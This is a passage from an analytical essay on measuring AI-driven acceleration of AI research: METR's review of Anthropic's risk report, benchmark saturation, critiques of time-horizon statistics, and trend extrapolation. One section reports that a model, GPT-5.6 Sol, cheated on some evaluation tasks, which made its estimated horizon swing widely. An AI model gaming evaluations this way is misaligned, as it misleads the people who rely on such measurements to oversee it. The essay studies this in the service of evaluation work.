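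thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extends the index forwards and finds Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and coming close to full automation by the end of that year. METR's interviews suggest an earlier stage. Staff described "signs of life" in autonomous work on model training, by which they meant that important contributions could come soon.

### Well-specified tasks at one company

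METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The AECI favours work whose results are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress in general. METR also saw evidence that the index can understate progress, since it has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Naam finds the first error more worrying. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI, where work is messier than in benchmarks and AI completes much shorter tasks than forecasts suggest. This does not directly contradict METR's finding, because Naam's data come from other companies and concern the length of tasks, not the AECI. He hardly uses Anthropic's data because, he says, the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The disagreement is likely to last until someone can track the same kind of real research work at Anthropic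 over time.

It is also unclear how much one company's speed-up affects the whole field. In a parallel case, Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of it.

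The ECI's frontier could bend in the same way if Anthropic's models improve faster than the rest and come to set most of the records. For now, 14 to 16 points a year on the public index and 29 on Anthropic's can both be accurate, because the AECI includes unreleased models and a point on one index need not equal a point on the other.

### The threshold of a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, ties safety measures to a doubling in the rate of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's test for "dramatic acceleration" is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. By that point, the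 company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it had not reached this point. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less confident in that assessment than before because models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests.

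METR also read the private version of the report. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

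METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In the week of METR's report, Anthropic filed the registration document for its share sale, which said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted text, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Her reading is reasonable if METR's central estimate is right, but a different baseline could change the conclusion. METR compares the current rate of progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If METR's baseline period was unusually slow for Anthropic, the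 ratio defined in the policy is below 2.

As the table of AI's contribution shows, Anthropic could be moving at twice its old pace, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, and still not be moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The company's August statement, as Benzinga reports it, and METR's doubling could therefore both be true. The policy's test is less strict about cause, because it only requires AI to be a plausible explanation.

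### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say publicly that Anthropic had done so. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that much of this material can be interpreted in several ways and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

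The AECI chart is public, so readers can partly check the 1.9 figure, but they cannot check the 80% figure. The hidden evidence changed some people's minds, which is the best indirect sign that it is persuasive. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi was not surprised and revised his views only slightly.

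METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models and used most of it for data analysis. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without such ties reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and improving its models' abilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

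Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

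That defence applies more clearly to technical methods than to totals such as staff or research compute. Publishing Anthropic's growth in either would help outsiders test the rival explanations and would give competitors little technical guidance. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks", including its position against the Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis would help settle the question of cause if it showed how much of the growth in research effort came from hiring, compute for experiments and AI labour.

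## Does the curve describe AI or the test?

Even a full account of Anthropic's staff and computers would leave some doubt about whether the speed-up was real, because METR measured it with an index built from benchmark scores. Any test can distort the curve drawn from it, and people rely heavily on a few such curves. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project called METR's task set the best benchmark available for "extrapolating to very capable AIs". Engineers and businesspeople repost METR's graph, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many office workers.

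### Scores near the ceiling

In fourteen months, models went from solving almost none of the problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, to solving almost all of them. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, with 50 research-level problems, the best score was about 5%. By May 2026 it was 48%. In June Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it. The model then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

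A chart of these scores has to be flat from now on, because at most 2.4 points remain, but mathematical ability may still be improving. In *AI #196*, his newsletter for the last week of November, thezvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Two models that solve all 43 problems get the same score on Tier 4, even if only one of them can also produce a proof like this. A flat line near 100% therefore can't show whether progress has continued or stopped.

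Errors in a test can also lower the highest achievable score below 100%. Epoch AI's correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers. If the answer key is wrong for a fifth of the questions, a flawless mathematician scores 80%, and the leading models' scores will level off at about 80% as if AI had reached a limit.

The opposite mistake is to fit an exponential to a score that has a ceiling. Between July 2025 and May 2026, the best Tier 4 score doubled about every three months. Extending that curve to September gives 118%, while a straight line through the same two scores gives 65%. Neither curve describes how mathematical ability grows, because the score also depends on how the problems vary in difficulty.

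A saturated test is no use for forecasting either. The essay *interpreting the metr time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of much later models, because tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet. METR introduced the time horizon to avoid this problem.

### Fourteen tasks

The time horizon has no upper limit, but METR calculates it from tasks that models pass or fail, and the score on those tasks is capped. Shashwat Goel, who co-wrote *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, criticized this in *How to game the METR plot*, a widely read piece from December 2025. He observes that the leading models' horizons moved through the one-to-four-hour range that year, and that METR's set had only 14 tasks of that length.

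Six tasks lowered METR's estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon. METR put it at 59 minutes, although the model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. The model had failed all six tasks of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the whole logistic curve down. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and Goel suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity because it can be dangerous.

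METR's researchers had also published descriptions of the tasks. Most of those in the critical range were cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems, and developers have commercial reasons to train models on both. Goel argues that a company could raise its horizon without meaning to, by training on the skills it wants to sell, and that the chart would then overstate progress in other areas.

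He also doubted that the straight line on METR's chart revealed much. He got almost the same line using only each model's overall accuracy, the lengths of the tasks and a fixed slope for the logistic curve. A commenter under his post gave the raw scores as 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Months of heavy investment had raised the score by nine points. When the scores are converted to time horizons, Opus 4.5 has twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3.

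A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the logistic function was not responsible for the exponential growth, because fitting a deliberately crude alternative to each model's results still produced it. The employee argued that the growth is exponential because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of the time humans take, raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate, and models fairly consistently do worse on longer tasks. Another commenter estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and got wider margins of error but a similar trend.

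This exchange settles most of Goel's statistical point. The exponential does come from a conversion, but the conversion depends on facts that could have been different. Models might have stalled for a year, or the time a task takes humans might have had little to do with how hard it is for models. Goel thought the second was nearly true once METR's tasks under a minute were left out. When a commenter removed them, the average success rate still fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 before. The share of the variation explained by length dropped from 83% to 51%, which METR staff considered a natural result of the narrower range.

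His objection that the tasks were few and predictable has held up better. One of the original paper's authors agreed that this was one of the main ways people overrate time horizons. METR has since added more tasks, but a larger sample of the same kind of software work does not address the concern that developers train for exactly that work.

### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

As models improve, the test also has fewer long tasks that they still fail. METR's January 2026 task set has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours. Suppose that all 31 take exactly eight hours, and that a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, a typical ratio.

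| 50% horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks | Extra tasks passed, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 64% | – |
| 32 hours | 77% | 4 |
| 64 hours | 86% | 3 |
| 128 hours | 92% | 2 |

Near the top of the test's range, two tasks make the difference between a horizon of 64 hours and one of 128. Cotra adds that METR had to guess human completion times more often for the longest tasks, and she declined to take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

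Scoring a few attempts differently can then matter more than any choice of curve. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, and Metavert's three figures for it run from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how evaluators score the cheating. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, which is four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

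Each of the three rules can bias the estimated horizon. Counting every cheat as a failure may deny the model credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for an ability the model did not show. If the model cheats mainly where it is stuck, leaving the attempts out removes its likely failures and makes the horizon too long.

Errors in the human times also affect individual horizons. In the re-analysis that left METR's doubling times almost unchanged, ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR averages only successful attempts, which makes difficult tasks look quicker than they are.

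### A re-analysis of the time horizon

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. In their simpler version, the odds of success follow this formula:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, α is the model's ability, and β sets how sharply success falls with difficulty. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR uses a straight line for f and usually gives each model its own β. Nguyen and Fithian use one β for all models and fit the shape of f to the data, using a spline (a flexible curve) that can only rise or stay level.

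Their fuller version uses item response theory. Each task has its own difficulty, scattered around the value that f predicts, and tasks from the same family can resemble each other. It also accounts for the tendency of a model's repeated attempts at one task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. Running a model many times on the same task therefore adds much less information than running it on new tasks.

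To test the two versions, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly withheld about a fifth of the 79 task families and used the rest to predict the withheld results. Both versions did better than a METR-style fit on all 12 measures of accuracy, though the difference was too small to be certain for most individual models. The gain came largely from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where f is nearly flat, and some of these models' new horizons lie outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. All the fits are nearly the same for the strongest models. The re-analysis therefore gives no reason to shorten the most recent horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

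They then plotted the ability, α, instead of the horizon. After rescaling, α matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizons did. In effect, METR's chart shows ability on an axis labelled in hours. This eases the concern that the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes made growth in 2024 look too fast. A literal time horizon would jump across that stretch after a small gain in ability, but METR's straight-line fit smooths out the jump.

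Nobody knows what f looks like for longer tasks. METR's tasks run up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that f may become flat or steep beyond that. If a week's work is hardly more difficult for an AI than two days' work, horizons will rise quickly without much improvement in the models, but if it is far more difficult, horizons will stall while ability keeps rising. How well the method works also depends on the field. METR found little connection between human time and AI success in video understanding, and Matthias Mertens and colleagues found a weak one across a broad range of paid work.

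### Tasks from real research

METR has acknowledged the gap between tests and work since it announced the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) said that AI agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled work such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between the trend and real-world impact was unclear. At the time, no company had published data on how its own agents performed on everyday tasks of different lengths.

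OpenAI did so in September 2026, Google followed with figures for a single period, and OpenAI published a longer series in November. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) argues from these data that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Predictions based on the ECI, converted at five points per doubling, are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

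OpenAI's own success rates are still below half on tasks of two to four hours, which supports his claim that the level is low, and the company says people are still central to its research. But the factor of 33 doesn't measure how much worse AI is at real work than at tests, because the two sides of the comparison also differ in other ways.

The estimates measure human time differently. METR's times are for a skilled newcomer, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. In its September report, OpenAI sorted tasks by the estimated time "a human" would need, without specifying how well that person knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, this could explain as much as a tenfold difference, which would leave a real gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

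The nine hours are also an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. The gap also looks wider at 80% than at 50%. A logistic curve through OpenAI's October figures puts the 80% horizon at one-eighth of the 50% horizon, compared with one-sixth to one-quarter on METR's tasks. In everyday work, even short tasks can fail because the instructions are vague or a tool breaks, and a high success rate leaves little room for such failures.

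### Level and growth

Shorter horizons on real work do not by themselves imply slower growth. If they were always 33 times shorter than horizons on tests, the two lines would be parallel on a logarithmic axis, with real work five doublings behind, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam accepts that exponential growth would quickly overcome such a gap, so his forecast depends on his other claim, that the gap is widening. Google's data cover only one period, so they cannot be used to test that claim.

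At OpenAI, the 50% horizon implied by the published success rates doubled about every five months between March and October. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that horizons on METR's new task set double every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks of about a working week. Over a year, doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten, while doubling every five months multiplies it by a little over five. On these rough figures, the gap between horizons on test tasks and on real tasks is widening, but agents are still improving rapidly on real tasks.

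Naam relies on the 80% horizon, which shows less progress. It barely rose when estimated from the same success rates, even though the odds of success rose 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours. Because the odds rose more on the longer tasks, the fitted curve became flatter. A flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length than a steeper curve with the same 50% horizon. Naam had more detailed data, including shorter tasks, but his comparison covers only June to October.

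These records don't show how much of the change comes from the models and how much from the tasks researchers choose to delegate. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. At those rates, a team that delegated equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks would have an overall success rate of 52%. With no change in the agents, that rate would rise to about 66% if monitoring grew to three quarters of the total, or fall if the team gained confidence and delegated more of the coding.

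OpenAI's September and November reports also count different things. The September figures include tasks in which researchers intervened, which they did at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. They leave out tasks whose outcome OpenAI's AI classifier could not determine. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so joining the two series would make a change of definition look like a change of ability.

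### Work that needs judgement

Success rates by type of work may be more informative than any average. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The ixbt.com article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models.

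That last figure covers a similar subject to the task from Kinniment and colleagues in which METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The results are hard to compare because a working environment is a lower standard than a useful new evaluation, but both suggest the agents are weak at this kind of work.

A score of zero, like a score of 100%, can hide improvement. Models could have gone from hopeless designs to nearly useful ones without scoring a point, so the test cannot yet measure how fast they are improving. Partial credit for partly useful designs would help. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the move towards creative tasks but said that much more work was needed.

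In OpenAI's interviews, researchers said people came up with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on the first stage of training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers still complained of sloppy output and poor taste in research questions. Yet 27 of 28 preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent with a short 80% horizon can evidently be very useful to someone who checks its work.

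### Scales for different questions

A percentage score is enough to tell which of two models is better at a given kind of problem, provided the test has questions near their level, but not how much better. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about speed require a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and that AI capability has no such scale.

Ability indexes and the logarithm of the time horizon are still the best available scales for judging whether the pace has changed, because a constant error in level doesn't change the slope. Lewis's objection limits what we can prove with them. A bend that appears on both the ECI and the time horizon is less likely to come from the spacing of one scale, but both use logistic curves and depend heavily on programming and mathematics, so the same distortion can affect both.

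Neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon is much help to a manager deciding what to delegate, who needs to know how often AI succeeds at that kind of work and whether that is reliable enough. The reliability required varies enormously. Lewis points out that any success rate above zero would be transformative for making scientific breakthroughs. A payroll system may be useless even if it is right 99% of the time. For research as a whole, the 50% horizon is more relevant where people can easily discard failures, and the 80% horizon where they can't.

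OpenAI has proposed using the loss after the first stage of training as a common measure of the pace of progress and, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*, urged other developers to publish theirs. This measure does not depend on a choice of tasks, and a model cannot improve its result with answers that only sound right. But companies would have to test their models on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning and would not settle the dispute about real work.

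A repeated trial on real tasks could show whether the curve describes AI or the test. OpenAI could draw a random sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in October and give them to both its March models and its newest ones, so that the mix of tasks stayed the same. Graders would not know which model had done the work, and people familiar with the code would supply the times humans need. To meet Goel's objection, an outside evaluator would keep the tasks secret and set the rules on cheating in advance. If the horizon on these tasks grew as fast as METR's, Naam's widening gap would be a product of the records he used. If it grew more slowly, METR's trend would be a poor guide to how soon AI can take over research.

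## Can the data tell the curves apart, and how far can they be extended?

Better tests would not settle the shape of the curve, because they only measure past performance. The early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential, so an S-curve and an exponential can fit the same measurements and diverge later.

### What early measurements reveal about a ceiling

Plotted against time, a logistic curve with ceiling K and inflection point m, y = K/(1 + e^(−c(t − m))), starts out close to the exponential x = K·e^(c(t − m)). Since e^(−c(t − m)) equals K/x, the logistic can be written in terms of that exponential:

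y = x/(1 + x/K)

At the inflection point, x equals K, so the S-curve has half the exponential's value. Three doublings earlier, x is K/8 and the S-curve is only 11% below the exponential.

| Position on the exponential | x/K | S-curve compared with the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Three doublings before the inflection point | 1/8 | 11% lower |
| Two doublings before | 1/4 | 20% lower |
| One doubling before | 1/2 | 33% lower |
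| At the inflection point | 1 | Half |
| One doubling after | 2 | One third |
| Three doublings after | 8 | One ninth |

Time horizon measurements are too imprecise to show the early gaps between an exponential and an S-curve. METR's 95% confidence interval for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of more than six. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, or redrawing the tasks at random many times and recalculating the horizon each time. If an exponential predicted 16 hours for a model released at the inflection point, the S-curve would predict 8 hours, just below that interval.

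Several models together are more informative than one, but the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, and a different growth rate can make the wrong curve fit the data. Suppose someone measures a logistic curve perfectly at six dates, spaced four months apart. The curve doubles every four months at first, and the last measurement comes four months before the inflection point. An exponential that doubles every four and a half months passes within 8% of all six points. Sixteen months after the last measurement, the exponential is almost five times as high as the logistic curve.

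Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem by separating an S-curve into growth and damping. Damping is a factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the curve approaches its ceiling. Early data contain a lot of information about growth but very little about damping. If we knew a curve was exactly logistic, three perfect measurements would be enough to calculate the ceiling. But if damping didn't begin until the curve was halfway to its ceiling, even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before then would fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well.

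Epidemiologists face this difficulty at the start of every outbreak. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) presents several versions of a disease model that differ in how many people each patient infects. All match the same early case counts, but some predict far more infections in the long run. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) likewise warns that a model's parameters can remain uncertain even when its curve fits the observations closely.

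Forecasters who fit an S-curve anyway tend to place its turning point close to the day of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues found this in a simulated epidemic when they fitted curves before the actual turning point. Early estimates of the ceiling also drift towards twice the current value, which is the ceiling of a logistic curve whose turning point is now. Ge and colleagues' estimate fits this pattern, since it puts the turning point five months before the newest model in their data.

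In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Modis and Alain Debecker (1994) used some 35,000 fits to simulated data to measure how uncertain an S-curve's estimated ceiling is. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. (Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, puts the confidence at 95%.) Time horizons don't meet the accuracy condition, because their margin of error is about a factor of two, and whether they cover half of an S-curve is the question in dispute.

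Modis also warns that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and that noise makes this worse. He compensates by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which was within the error he expected.

### Four trajectories through METR's data

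*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an essay on LessWrong, addresses this question for time horizons. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then draws a line through the horizons. The essay instead estimates the horizons and the trend together, using data up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Its method is a form of item response theory. Like METR, it assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but it lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian's fuller version does. It also lets some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

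The author treated each AI model's ability as a function of its release date plus a random deviation, and tried four shapes for that function: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. Because ability corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, the straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and the quadratic means it grows faster than exponentially.

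The four curves fit almost equally well. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. All four curves scored 0.067, while always predicting 50% would score 0.25. On a second measure, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities each curve gives to results left out of the fit, the four totals differed by at most about 6 points.

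Their forecasts differ much more. The table, from the same essay, gives the average dates at which the 50% horizon reaches a month and 125 years of human work, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. The AI Futures Project has linked a 125-year horizon to the automation of programming.

| Curve of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
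| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic reach the first threshold ten months apart and the second two years and seven months apart. On the straight line, horizons double every 4.3 months. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the range of dates assumed at the outset. METR's record therefore provides almost no evidence about when, or whether, such a singularity would come.

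The near tie may be due to how the curves were scored. Each AI model has its own adjustment to ability, so its ability can be estimated from its results on other tasks, whatever curve is fitted to the release dates. If the scoring leaves out one result at a time, as is usual, the shape of the curve can make little difference. A stricter test leaves out all the later models. Epoch AI did this and found that a single straight line predicted poorly from 2023 onwards.

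The author revised the essay after Kwa pointed out that METR had data on older models. Adding them hardly changed the scores but revealed a kink that no single smooth trend captured well. Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted a line with one break and allowed for errors in the human times. The line broke in early 2024 and was more than seven times as steep afterward. When Korenblit combined the broken line with a straight one to get the best predictions, the broken line received 64% of the weight, which Korenblit calls a lean and not a clear win. The break is also much sharper than METR's own doubling times suggest.

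A second claim in the essay has held up less well. The author distinguished a "typical" 80% horizon, for tasks of average difficulty for their length, from a "marginal" one, for tasks picked at random. The two differ because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. The author argued that METR reports the typical horizon, and so overstates what models can do at 80% reliability by about a factor of ten.

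Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks, easy and hard. The essay's author then conceded that the description of METR's method was wrong, but doubted that the method matched either definition. For the newest model at the time, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, compared with about 110 minutes under the essay's typical definition and 5 minutes under its marginal one.

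Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, also used the marginal definition and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects the difference comes from tasks nobody had timed, whose lengths were estimated instead. He recalls hearing that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurement. The essay treats such errors as real differences in difficulty, which shortens the marginal horizon. METR thought in March 2026 that its 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer, but was very uncertain.

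None of this makes much difference to the choice between curves, but switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the predicted date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months on the straight line and 11 months on the quadratic.

### Predictions, inputs and error bands

More precise measurements would help, but they take a lot of work. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a discussion of METR's tasks, one commenter says that timing people on two of the task collections had taken several researcher-years and was still incomplete. The commenter expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length.

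An easier check is to publish a forecast before the result is known. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* describes how this can go wrong. Its author had used Anthropic's index to predict a time horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, but the index score was for the version launched in April, and METR had tested an earlier one. Even with matching versions, the test would have been weak, because METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours includes 40.3 along with many very different predictions. A useful forecast has to specify the model version, the task set and a result that would count against it.

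Forecasters can also use information from outside the curve, such as a known growth rate. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and repeated the exercise 500 times. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they had to infer the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. Their prior assumption that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value, made the task easier. Knowing the growth rate reduced the bias, but individual estimates varied slightly more.

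For AI, the most useful outside information concerns inputs. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so orders and construction roughly indicate supply two or three years ahead. Over longer periods, money limits how far spending can grow. If spending on the largest training run keeps rising 2.8-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $22 billion in three years, which a few companies might be able to afford. In ten years it would cost $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the world economy now produces in a year.

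Growth in compute must therefore slow within the decade unless hardware becomes cheaper much faster. Performance would then improve more slowly, but it wouldn't necessarily plateau. Suppose growth in compute drops from fourfold to one-and-a-half-fold a year, while better algorithms still cut the compute needed to a third each year. Effective compute then grows 4.5-fold a year instead of twelvefold. If performance rises with the logarithm of effective compute, it keeps rising at about 60% of its old pace. Limits on data are harder to forecast, because researchers keep finding ways around them and nobody knows how long they can continue to do so.

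The history of other technologies gives an idea of how wrong extrapolations usually are. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) took yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. From each past date, they used the previous five annual changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

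They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. Each year cost moves by the average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If the forecaster has m years of changes and looks τ years ahead, the squared error grows in proportion to:

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further the forecast extends. The forecast errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for similarity between shocks in neighbouring years, which makes the errors larger. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that progress was slightly slower than the trend.

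Costs that fell faster were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest in the sample, by more than half each year on average. For a technology that volatile, with seven years of data, the formula that best matched Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors gives about a two-in-three chance that the true value will be within a factor of about 2.4 of the forecast after one year, 8.6 after three years and 220 after ten. Farmer and Lafond did not test whether faster change is also less predictable for abilities. If it is, forecasts of time horizons should be at least as uncertain as these, because time horizons have grown faster than sequencing costs fell.

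Plotting progress against a variable other than time does not remove these errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both are wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander offers a rule of thumb for people who think they understand none of this. Under the rule, which he calls Lindy's Law, a trend we cannot explain should last, at the median, as long again as it has lasted already. He compares this to walking past a geyser and knowing only that it last erupted ten minutes ago. Another eruption within the hour seems likely, but would be very unlikely if the last one had been 100,000 years ago.

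The rule follows from assuming that we arrive at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend is a years old, the chance that it ends within the next s years is:

s/(a + s)

By this formula, a trend has a one-half chance of ending within a further period equal to its current age. Alexander dates the era of scaling up models from 2019, so in May 2026 the trend was seven years old. Its chance of ending within two more years was therefore 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

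The answer depends heavily on the start date. If the trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it was 20 months old in May 2026, and the chance that it ends within two years rises to 55%. By November 2026 the trend was 26 months old and that chance had fallen to 48%, only because the trend had lasted six more months.

The two start dates belong to different trends. Time horizons have shown some form of exponential growth since 2019, but they have doubled about every four months only since 2024. Both percentages can be right, because the fast pace could end and growth could return to the older seven-month doubling. The earlier date is the right one for judging whether AI will keep improving exponentially, and the later one is right for extending the recent line on METR's chart. Alexander describes the rule as predicting when a trend "changes shape", which is awkward for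 his argument because the slope had changed in 2024.

Modis offers a reason to keep the longer history. He argues that a forecast already reflects the kinds of events that happened while its data were accumulating. If competitors regularly launched powerful new products during that time, another launch is no reason to abandon the forecast. Reasoning models could be an event of this kind. The case would be stronger if METR's data contained several such steps and not mainly one.

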